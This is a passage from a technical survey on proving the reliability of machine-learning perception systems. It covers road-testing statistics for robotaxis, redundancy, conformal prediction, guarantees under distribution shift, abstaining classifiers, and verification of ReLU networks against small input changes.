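| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance that the test shows it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

They concluded that nobody could drive such distances before putting the cars on sale. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive even the 275 million miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since covered about that distance without a driver. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts the total at 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and reports that this is still too few to analyse fatal crashes separately. It is enough to compare injury crashes. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in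 the same areas. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 crashes where about 1,020 would be expected at the human rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo computed the comparison itself, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that it leaves out motorways, comes from cities with practically no snow, and doesn't match the time of day. The miles also go back to 2019, but a binomial bound for today's software could count only miles driven by that version. Because the miles test the whole car, they give little information about the error rate of its perception.

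Kalra and Paddock's largest figures apply to a car that is only slightly better than a human driver. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below their benchmark, exact Poisson calculations show a good chance of demonstrating that it is better than human drivers within about 580 million miles, even if two deaths occurred. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Part of the problem for cars is therefore that the evidence, though it may well arrive, would take years of driving on public roads to collect.

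### Prior evidence, simulation and targeted sampling

One reply is that nobody starts from ignorance. Engineers know how a system was built and how similar ones have performed, and Bayesian statistics can combine this with test results. Littlewood and Strigini did the calculation. An observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, should believe that it will survive another t hours with probability

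t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who starts with almost no knowledge of a system's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. Supporting a claim of a median life of 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. To claim a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, the observer must essentially have believed the system was that reliable before the test.

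A development method's track record gives little support for such a belief. If all n earlier products met the requirement, the probability that the next one does is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from ignorance. After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing to meet the requirement. Expert judgement has a similar problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for treating the expert's confidence formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands. The remaining 1% of doubt could include the possibility that the system always fails, so the probability of failure on the next demand might be as high as 1%.

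Simulation can produce crashes, fog and running children in any quantity, but a test in a simulator gives a guarantee only about the simulator's distribution. If no event's probability differs between simulator and road by more than τ, the error on the road is at most the simulated error plus τ. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹, τ would have to be below 10⁻⁹, and checking that on road data is again limited by the rule of three. Bensalem and colleagues favour simulation at the design stage, but they also want a rigorous argument that the gap between simulation and reality is closed, because photo-realistic images are not necessarily realistic.

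Importance sampling spends the tests where failures are likely. The team draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours dangerous scenes, then multiplies each error by a weight that undoes the bias:

R(h) = average over x drawn from Q of [ D(x)/Q(x) · (1 if h errs on x, otherwise 0) ]

Suppose one frame in a million shows a pedestrian at night in fog, and the detector misses 1% of them. These misses add 10⁻⁸ to the true error, and random testing would need hundreds of millions of frames to detect them. By testing 10,000 foggy night scenes, the team can bound the miss rate at 1.18% and, if it knows the one-in-a-million frequency, the contribution to the error at 1.18 × 10⁻⁸. This tightens the bound for hazards that the team has anticipated. Other rare scenes get few tests or none, so the only limit on their share of the error is still 3/m.

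### Redundancy and independence

If one detector isn't reliable enough, a car could carry three and take a majority vote. Butler and Finelli show why this is attractive. If each detector fails with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability about 3p². For p = 10⁻⁶ and one decision per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and engineers could measure each detector's p in a feasible test.

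Without independence, the same three versions could have an hourly failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1%. The voted system's reliability depends on P(E₁ ∧ E₂), the probability that two versions fail on the same input. This probability must also be tiny, so it takes just as long to measure. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

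Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programming teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else, then each has an error rate of one in 1,000. But two versions fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times the rate under independence.

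Fog and darkness are the hard inputs for perception. Two networks trained on the same photographs are unlikely to fail independently. A camera and a radar are more likely to do so because they rely on different physics, but that argument makes independence plausible and does not prove it. Bensalem and colleagues therefore suggest that where failures may be correlated, a system-level proof should use an error limit for the current input instead of an average for the whole model.

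### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction seems to offer something close to that. It assigns each input a set of labels, with a guarantee that the set contains the correct one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates it with 99% sets for three photographs of a fox squirrel, and all three sets include the right label. The usual procedure needs a trained network and m held-out examples, called the calibration set.

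1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y seems a poor fit for input x, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives to y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example with its correct label, and sort the m results.
3. For a permitted miss rate α, let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

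With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest score.

The proof uses only exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Add the new input, with its unknown correct label, to the calibration set. By symmetry, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to m + 1, leaving ties aside. The output set contains the correct label exactly when that rank is at most k, which has probability k/(m + 1) ≥ 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. The network may be as bad as it likes, though a bad one produces large sets. (The next section deals with what happens when exchangeability fails.)

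The 99% is an average over new inputs and over calibration sets. A company has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives may be below 99%. For a set of 999 images, the binomial calculation gives a coverage of at least 98.4% for the installed system, at 95% confidence.

Averaging over inputs is the more serious limitation, because an average can conceal poor results in a subgroup. If 5% of frames come from night driving, a detector can have 99% coverage overall with 100% by day and only 80% at night. Similarly, Clubic cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but 4% more in Austin.

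The developer can calibrate day and night separately, and then the proof holds for each group. This needs at least 99 labelled examples per group for α = 1%, and many more for a stable result. Someone also has to name the groups in advance.

Without assumptions about D, no useful procedure can guarantee coverage for each individual image. Suppose a procedure guaranteed 99% coverage for every image under any distribution. Consider a photograph of an empty road, and a second distribution that differs from D only in a tiny neighbourhood of that photograph, where the correct label is "pedestrian". The calibration set will almost certainly contain nothing from that neighbourhood, so the procedure behaves the same under both distributions. To meet its guarantee under both, it must include each of the labels "empty road" and "pedestrian" at least 99% of the time, and therefore both together at least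 98% of the time. The same argument applies to nearly every other photograph, so the prediction sets are useless.

Conformal prediction also needs a very large number of examples to bound rare failures. If the target miss rate is 10⁻⁹ and there are fewer than about a billion calibration examples, k exceeds m and the only valid output is the set of all labels. The National Academies also find no general method yet for expressing uncertainty about more complex outputs, such as the shape of a tumour or the future paths of everyone on a street.

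### Evidence for an aircraft's camera

Aviation authorities long avoided the question because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour excluded software faults. Authorities instead ask how developers specified, wrote and checked conventional software. This approach makes little provision for a program known to be wrong on some inputs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company, addressed the problem in the 2020 report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. Their main example was a camera system that locates the runway during a landing. They considered generalisation bounds as one source of evidence, and extended the usual development cycle with checks on the data and the learning process. A second report, in 2021, covered a camera that detects other aircraft.

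EASA's March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one. In it, the agency asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds and check them on test data. In November 2025 the agency released more detailed specifications for consultation.

Most bounds computed from training data are loose, so guarantees have to rest mainly on held-out tests, which are also limited. To show that a camera loses the runway on fewer than one approach in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. Filming at a higher frame rate doesn't help, because all the frames of one approach share the same runway, weather and lens. Keeping a pilot in charge makes such a rate more tolerable, but safety then depends on the pilot and camera rarely failing on the same approach, and in fog both may well fail.

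The field lacks a theorem that derives a limit on rare failures from a moderate amount of testing. Such a theorem would need a condition on a perception system's failures that a team can confirm in, say, a million hours of operation, and a proof that under this condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system fails less than once in a billion hours. For redundant sensors, the theorem would have to bound P(E₁ ∧ E₂) by a function of quantities large enough to measure. Butler and Finelli saw the only hope in this kind of reformulation, because mathematicians could assess it before anyone ran an experiment. For conformal prediction, the proof would have to guarantee coverage within every group of scenes where failures cluster, including groups that nobody listed beforehand, while keeping the prediction sets small enough to act on.

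## Guarantees when deployment differs from training

Held-out tests and training data can be used to bound a network's error on the distribution D that the examples came from. If a car company then sells its pedestrian detector in another country, the camera frames come from a new distribution D′, with different streets, weather and clothing. A proof about the error on D′ needs an assumption about how D′ relates to D, and which assumption is suitable depends on what has changed.

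### Three kinds of shift

- Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A detector trained in California meets snow. The frames look different, but anyone labelling them would apply the same rule as before.
- Under label shift, the labels change in frequency but the inputs belonging to each label look the same as before. Half the training frames show a pedestrian, while on a country road only one in a hundred does.
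- Under concept shift, the same input gets a different label. The company decides that a person on an electric scooter now counts as a pedestrian.

Label shift is the easiest to deal with. If a share π of the new frames shows pedestrians, the error on D′ is π times the miss rate plus (1 − π) times the false-alarm rate. This can't exceed the larger of the two rates, whatever π is, so the team can prove a limit for every possible label shift with two held-out tests, one per label. The team can also estimate π without new labels. For example, if the detector misses 5% of pedestrians, raises a false alarm on 2% of other frames, and reports a pedestrian in 6.65% of the new frames, then π is about 5%. All of this assumes that the frames within each label look the same as before, but pedestrians on country roads may well look different from those in cities.

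Concept shift is the hardest kind because the labelling rule can change while the frames stay the same, so only new labels can reveal it. Most of the theory therefore deals with covariate shift, or with mixtures in which the labelling rule changes only a little.

### A second set of ImageNet photographs

ImageNet-V2 is a later collection of 10,000 photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, gathered by nearly the same procedure. When Göring and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with frozen features on this set, the error rose from 20.9% to 37.5% and the certified limit from 23.1% to 43.0%.

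Part of this rise may be unrelated to the shift, because each dataset had its own classifier, which could use about 40 labelled images per class for ImageNet but only eight for ImageNet-V2. The smaller dataset also explains why the margin between measured and certified error is wider for ImageNet-V2, at 5.5 points instead of 2.2. Göring and colleagues attribute the wider margin to the harder setting, but their formula gives almost exactly these margins for 2,000 and 10,000 evaluation images.

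The 43.0% figure comes from a held-out test on the new source, which required labels for all 10,000 new photographs. A developer who had only the original ImageNet could not have computed it. The limit of 23.1% does not apply to photographs from anywhere else.

### A bound on the cost of a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error under D′ that uses mostly information from D. Let H be a family of classifiers with two possible labels. Then every h in H satisfies

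R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + ½ · d(D, D′) + λ

R_D(h) is the true error on the training distribution. The divergence d(D, D′) measures how differently the two distributions can make members of H disagree with each other:

d(D, D′) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_D( h(x) ≠ h′(x) ) − P_D′( h(x) ≠ h′(x) ) |

The number λ is the smallest value of R_D(h*) + R_D′(h*) that any single classifier h* in H achieves. It is small if one classifier in H works well on both D and D′.

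The proof has three steps. First, if h errs on a new input, then either h* also errs on it or the two disagree. Second, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ · d(D, D′) higher on D′ than on D. Third, on D they disagree only when at least one of them errs, which happens with probability at most R_D(h) + R_D(h*). Combining these gives the bound. If the error on D is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 3%, then the error on D′ is at most 10%.

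A held-out test on D bounds R_D(h), and unlabelled frames from both sources are enough to estimate the divergence. However, even for a family of VC dimension 10, the statistical margin in the theorem drops below ten percentage points only with more than 400,000 frames from each source. Estimating the divergence also requires finding the classifier that best tells the two sources apart, which is computationally intractable for most families. A team that uses a merely good classifier may underestimate the divergence, in which case the bound is no longer proven.

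λ can't be measured without labels from D′, since it includes an error on D′. People often assume that it is small because a human can label both kinds of frame. But λ concerns the classifiers in H, and choosing a larger H to make it small has a cost. If H contains two networks that agree on every clear frame and disagree on every foggy one, then half the divergence between clear and foggy weather is 1, and the bound is vacuous. Large families of neural networks probably contain such pairs for any two sources that a network can tell apart.

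If the team can label a few new frames, it can train on a weighted mixture of the two errors, α · R_D′ + (1 − α) · R_D. The same paper proves that this mixture differs from the error on D′ by at most (1 − α)(½ · d(D, D′) + λ). But the labels may be more useful for testing. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 new frames, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its error on D′, with 95% confidence, whatever λ is.

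### Two worlds that produce the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) that no algorithm can guarantee low deployment error without both a small divergence and a small λ, even if the labelling rule is the same in training and deployment. A simplified version of their construction reduces each frame to a single number, its brightness on a scale from 1 to 2,000. H contains the rules that label a frame "pedestrian" if its brightness is below some threshold and "no pedestrian" otherwise.

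Suppose the training camera produces only odd values and the new camera only even ones, all equally often. All the training frames are labelled "no pedestrian". The even values could all mean "no pedestrian" too, or they could all mean "pedestrian". The labelled training frames and the unlabelled new frames are the same in both cases, so no learning algorithm can distinguish them. A classifier that is wrong on a share p of the new frames in one case is wrong on 1 − p in the other, so its error is at least 50% in one of them.

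Yet most of the usual premises hold. No brightness value has two different labels, so this is pure covariate shift. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval of values, and any interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and the even values, so half the divergence is at most 0.1%. H also contains a perfect rule for each source. Only λ distinguishes the two worlds. It equals 0 in the first and 1 in the second, but computing it requires labels from the new camera.

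A similar construction shows that a small λ is not enough if the divergence is large. With brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the training labels are "pedestrian" up to 0.97, "no pedestrian" from there to 0.99, and "pedestrian" above that. All the new frames lie above 0.99, again on values that the training camera never produces. If they show pedestrians, a threshold of 1 classifies them all correctly and is wrong on 2% of the training data. If they don't, a threshold of 0.97 classifies them all correctly and is wrong on 1% of the training data. λ is therefore at most 2% in both cases, but the learner still has to guess which case holds.

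The same example shows that a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, can increase error. Ordinary training picks the threshold 0.97, while weighted training picks the top. This change reduces the error on the new frames from 100% to zero in one world but raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

An assumption of covariate shift doesn't exclude these worlds, though they are artificial in that nobody expects pedestrians to appear and vanish as brightness goes from odd to even. Excluding them requires a further assumption about how labels vary between similar inputs, and even strong assumptions may not be enough. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes that the two distributions are closely related and that a small family of classifiers contains a perfect one. The number of examples needed still grows without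 limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of these examples can be unlabelled.

### Shifts of limited size

One can instead assume that the deployment distribution D′ lies within a stated distance of the training distribution D. A distributionally robust bound is an upper limit on the error that holds for every distribution within that distance.

| Premise about D′ | Limit on the error under D′ | Example |
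|---|---|---|
| No input is more than Λ times as likely under D′ as under D | Λ · R_D(h) | Λ = 5 gives 5% |
| No event's probability differs by more than τ | R_D(h) + τ | τ = 5% gives 6% |
| KL(D′‖D) ≤ ρ | The largest q with kl(q‖R_D(h)) ≤ ρ | ρ = 0.1 gives 8% |

These limits don't depend on the network, and the second is already used for simulators, but it is hard to justify a value for Λ, τ or ρ. As Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate τ accurately from finite samples if the distributions are arbitrary. For images, τ may also be close to 1 even when the change looks trivial. For example, a new camera with a slightly different noise pattern produces frames that the old one would almost never have produced. If D′ arises from D by changing every input by at most ε, the worst-case error R(h, ε) is a better limit, and the next sections deal with computing it.

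Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels for each input, also needs a premise of this kind, because calibration examples from D and a new input from D′ are no longer exchangeable. If the shift is a covariate shift and the team knows the ratio w(x) = D′(x)/D(x), it can restore the guarantee by weighting. The threshold q becomes the smallest score for which

sum of w(xᵢ) over examples with score at most q ≥ (1 − α) · ( sum of all w(xᵢ) + w(x) )

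where x is the new input. If no score satisfies this, the procedure outputs every label. The proof follows the earlier one, except that the new example now takes each rank with a probability proportional to the weight of the example at that rank.

Suppose 10 out of 999 calibration frames show night scenes, but half of the frames in deployment do. Each night frame then has a weight of about 50 and each day frame about 0.5, for a total of about 1,000. For a new night frame and α = 1%, the right-hand side is about 1,040, which is more than the total, so no threshold satisfies the condition. Every night frame therefore gets the answer "pedestrian or no pedestrian", which is always correct but gives no information. The team would need about 5,000 calibration frames to avoid this.

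If the team knows only a limit on the shift, it can calibrate for a lower miss rate. If the shift makes no event more than Λ times as likely, calibrating for a miss rate of α/Λ guarantees a miss rate of at most α under D′. If the shift changes no event's probability by more than τ, it adds at most τ to the miss rate.

### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

A classifier that may decline to answer can do without any premise about the distance between D and D′. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, named after the letters they use for the two distributions. The learner gets n labelled examples from D and n unlabelled inputs from D′. It outputs a classifier h and a set A of inputs that it agrees to classify. With probability at least 1 − δ, these must satisfy

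P_D( x not in A ) + P_D′( h(x) ≠ f(x) and x in A ) ≤ ε

Here f is the correct labelling rule. It must belong to a family of finite VC dimension d and be the same in training and deployment, which rules out concept shift.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the training examples. At the start, A contains all inputs.
2. Search the family for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only those still in A.
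3. If there is one, remove from A every input on which h and c disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that it accepts but h misclassifies make up at most a fraction ε of the new inputs, because otherwise the correct rule f would have qualified as c. The algorithm never removes a training example, and a VC argument extends this to fresh inputs from D, so it rejects only a few of them.

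The theorem guarantees an error of at most 2ε* on D′ and a rejection rate of at most ε* on D, where ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n. With d = 10, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, these limits are about 27% and 14%. The leading term shrinks like √(d/n), more slowly than the d/n rate of ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families no learner can do better. They also proved a security version, in which similar limits hold for a test batch even if an attacker with unlimited computing power, who knows h and the algorithm, replaces any of its inputs with anything.

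The unlabelled inputs are essential to this. An attacker who finds one frame that fools the detector can submit it thousands of times, and each copy looks normal on its own, so the attack is visible only when the inputs are examined together. In an experiment on handwritten letters, half the test images were near-copies of eight misclassified letters, each with one pixel changed slightly. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides about each image separately, rejected 24% of the test images and still had an error rate of 77%. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell test images from training images, kept both its rejection rate and its error rate low. The experiment does not test the theorem, because the simplified variant lacks the repeated search used in the proof.

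The theorem doesn't limit how often a car company's detector abstains on D′, so in unfamiliar weather it may abstain on every frame. The theorem also measures errors as a share of all new inputs, so a detector that accepts only 1% of them could be wrong on every one it accepts and still meet a 1% error limit. The algorithm needs a batch of new frames before it can decide, which suits a nightly review of uploaded images better than a moving car. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that error and rejection both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

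Rejectron also assumes a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in a family, a problem that is NP-hard even for very simple families. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that its abstaining algorithms aren't robust to small changes in an input, though they may abstain on the altered input instead of misclassifying it.

### Accepting or raising an alarm

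Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for algorithms that run fast without such a subroutine. In their model, called TDS learning, the algorithm sees the same data but judges the new source as a whole. It either outputs a classifier or raises an alarm, and has to meet two conditions:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if it outputs a classifier, that classifier has an error of at most ε on D′.
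- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under D′ as under D, it outputs a classifier with probability at least 1 − δ.

One method works for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The training data locate the boundary with a small uncertainty, so the plausible boundaries disagree only on inputs in a thin wedge. The algorithm counts the new inputs in the wedge and raises an alarm if there are too many.

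A more general method compares the moments of the new inputs with those of D, where moments are averages of products of up to k input coordinates. If the moments nearly match, the squared difference between two low-degree polynomials has nearly the same average on the new inputs as under D. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The method works for any family whose members fit tightly between two polynomials, one above and one below. In the table, N is the number of input coordinates.

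| Family of classifiers | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave, standardised | Polynomial in N and 1/ε |
| Linear, no label noise | Gaussian | N^O(log 1/ε) |
| Linear, with label noise | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 values | N^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ linear classifiers | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 values | N^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
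| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on ±1 values | N^O(log(s/ε)) |

With label noise, the error limit becomes ε plus a constant multiple of λ, and the paper proves that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. For other families, TDS learning is impractical. When the classifier is a convex region and the inputs are Gaussian, any TDS algorithm needs time exponential in N, while ordinary learning needs time exponential in only about √N.

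These results are far from applying to camera images. Photographs aren't Gaussian, and a frame with 921,600 colour values has about 3 × 10²² different products of four values. The completeness condition is also weak, because the algorithm may raise an alarm at any difference between D and D′, even a harmless one.

Later work has improved the theory on several of these points. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives faster algorithms for intersections of linear classifiers and proves limits on the speed of a broad class of algorithms. In 2025 Klivans, Stavropoulos and two co-authors extended the model to small neural networks with real-valued outputs. "Tolerant" versions of the model must also accept a D′ that is merely close to D. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, for tolerant versions and for PQ learning,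 the average gap between the two polynomials must be small, but the average squared gap need not be. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies selective learning to machines that imitate an expert's actions in environments whose dynamics may change arbitrarily.

The assumptions about the training inputs can't just be dropped. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that without them TDS learning is computationally as hard as PQ learning, even though an alarm about a whole source seems much cruder than a decision about each input. The proof uses the alarms to make decisions about individual inputs. An algorithm that raises an alarm has distinguished m inputs from D′ from m inputs from D, so it must also be able to distinguish single inputs, with an advantage of order 1/m. Applying this repeatedly divides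 the input space into three kinds of region: those where the algorithm accepts and supplies a classifier; those that contain almost only new inputs, which the combined system rejects; and those that contain almost no new inputs, where any answer will do.

Even linear classifiers are therefore hard to learn in the TDS model when D is arbitrary. A fast algorithm would also solve the problem of learning DNF formulas (logical "ors" of "ands"), which has been open for decades. The same paper avoids this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees any new inputs. This may be difficult in practice with images, because an input constructed by an algorithm may not look like anything a person could label.

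### Detecting unknown classes

Out-of-distribution detection is the practical counterpart of these methods. The system assigns familiar inputs to known classes and reports anything else, such as a kangaroo on the road, as unknown. It is usually trained without any examples of the unknown kind, labelled or unlabelled.

No detector can recognise every possible new source of inputs. If a source produces only inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, the detector will miss it entirely. Even if the detector knew the training and new distributions exactly, its false-alarm and miss rates would add up to at least 1 − τ, where τ is the largest difference between the two distributions in any event's probability. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, made this kind of limit precise within PAC theory. They found a necessary condition for the problem to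 be learnable and used it to prove impossibility theorems for several settings. They also argue that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, which leaves room for detectors that work.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of success. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough in every case covered, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case. This difference matters for a certificate because a non-uniform result guarantees that some finite number of examples is enough, but that number can depend on unknown facts about the source, so a developer may not know when to stop collecting data.

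The missing theorem for cameras would concern a deep network h trained on labelled frames from D, and a test that a computer can run on m unlabelled frames from D′. If the test accepts, R_D′(h) would have to be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The test would have to accept when D′ equals D and under ordinary variation in weather, streets and lenses, and m would have to be small enough that the frames can be collected before anyone relies on the detector. Because of the two-worlds argument, the proof would need a premise about how labels vary between similar images, and a way to justify that premise for D′ without labelling frames from it. No test on unlabelled frames can detect concept shift, so the theorem would also need a limit on how much the labelling rule can change, or a proof that a stated number of fresh labels is enough to detect a change that matters.

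## Proving by computation that small changes to the input cannot change the output

Even if every attack on an image fails, its norm ball may still contain an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that takes one trained network, one image and a radius, and tries to prove that the label stays the same everywhere in the ball.

### The query and why it is hard

Let fᵢ(x) be the network's score for label i, and let y be the correct label of x. The local robustness query asks whether

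f_y(x′) − fᵢ(x′) > 0 for every other label i and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a box in which every colour value varies separately by up to ε.

Most verifiers are built for ReLU networks, whose non-linear step is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each hidden unit is either active and passes z on, or inactive and outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly finds the lowest value of f_y − fᵢ. But a network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

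Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that deciding exactly whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this for every ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size. The problem is in NP because anyone who is told the right pattern can confirm it with one linear program. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". One such encoding works as follows:

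1. Create one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Centre the box at 0.5 with radius 0.5, so that every input ranges from 0 to 1.
2. For each clause, add a unit such as ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). At inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. For each variable, add ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1), which is 0 at both ends of the range and positive in between.
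4. Let label A's score be the sum of all these terms, and label B's score 0.

The sum is never negative, and it is 0 only at values that satisfy every clause. The output is therefore label A everywhere in the box exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast exact verifier could solve 3-SAT quickly.

This concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a test set of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded in a similar way. Four of the competing tools solved all 100.

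### Interval bounds, worked by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network:

- x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6].
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7], and so does h₁.
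- x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7], and so does h₂.
- y lies in [1.3 − 0.7, 1.7 − 0.3] = [0.6, 1.4].

These limits are sound, since y can't leave them, but they are too wide. To reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in h₂ and 1.1 in h₁ at the same time. Both hidden units are active throughout the box, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. If the network's label depended on y staying above 0.7, intervals would fail to prove that the label stays the same, even though it does.

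The gap can be much wider in larger networks. Suppose an input influences an output through 100 active hidden units, and every weight along the way is +1 or −1 at random. Interval arithmetic adds up the sizes of all 100 contributions, giving a sensitivity of 100. Most of the contributions cancel, so the true sensitivity is about 8 on average.

### Linear bounds and branching

Linear bound propagation accounts for the cancellation by describing each unit with linear formulas of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the example, it finds y = 2x₂ and gives the exact range.

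It becomes inexact when a unit may be either active or inactive. With a radius of 0.5, x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [0, 1], so z = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. The verifier then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

s · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.375, for any slope s from 0 to 1

The upper line gives y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.375 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375, which is at least −0.25. The lower line, with slope s, gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − s(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2.5 when s = 0 and at most 2 when s = 1. Modern verifiers search for the best slopes by gradient ascent.

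The true range is [0, 2], so the lower limit is still too low. Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the box into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ is active and y = 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Because x₂ − x₁ is positive in this case, y is also less than (x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₂, so it can't exceed 2.

| Method | Range of y, radius 0.1 | Range of y, radius 0.5 |
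|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 to 1.4 | −1 to 2.5 |
| Linear bounds | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.25 to 2 |
| Linear bounds and branching | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 |

For a real network, the verifier repeatedly bounds each case, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest on another uncertain unit, stopping if it finds a counterexample. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the case is linear and a linear program can decide it, so the method is complete as well as sound. However, n uncertain units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so a practical verifier often runs out of time and returns "unknown".

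The strongest current tool is α,β-CROWN, where α stands for the adjustable slopes and β for the multiple of the case condition (here x₂ − x₁) that the verifier adds to tighten a bound.

### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Ordinary networks are hard to verify even with branching. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers can't certify even adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Certified training therefore uses the bounds during training. For each training image, it computes interval bounds on all the differences f_y − fᵢ, and then the loss the network would have if every difference were at its lower bound. This loss is at least as high as the loss under any attack in the ball. Reducing it pushes the network towards weights that give narrow intervals.

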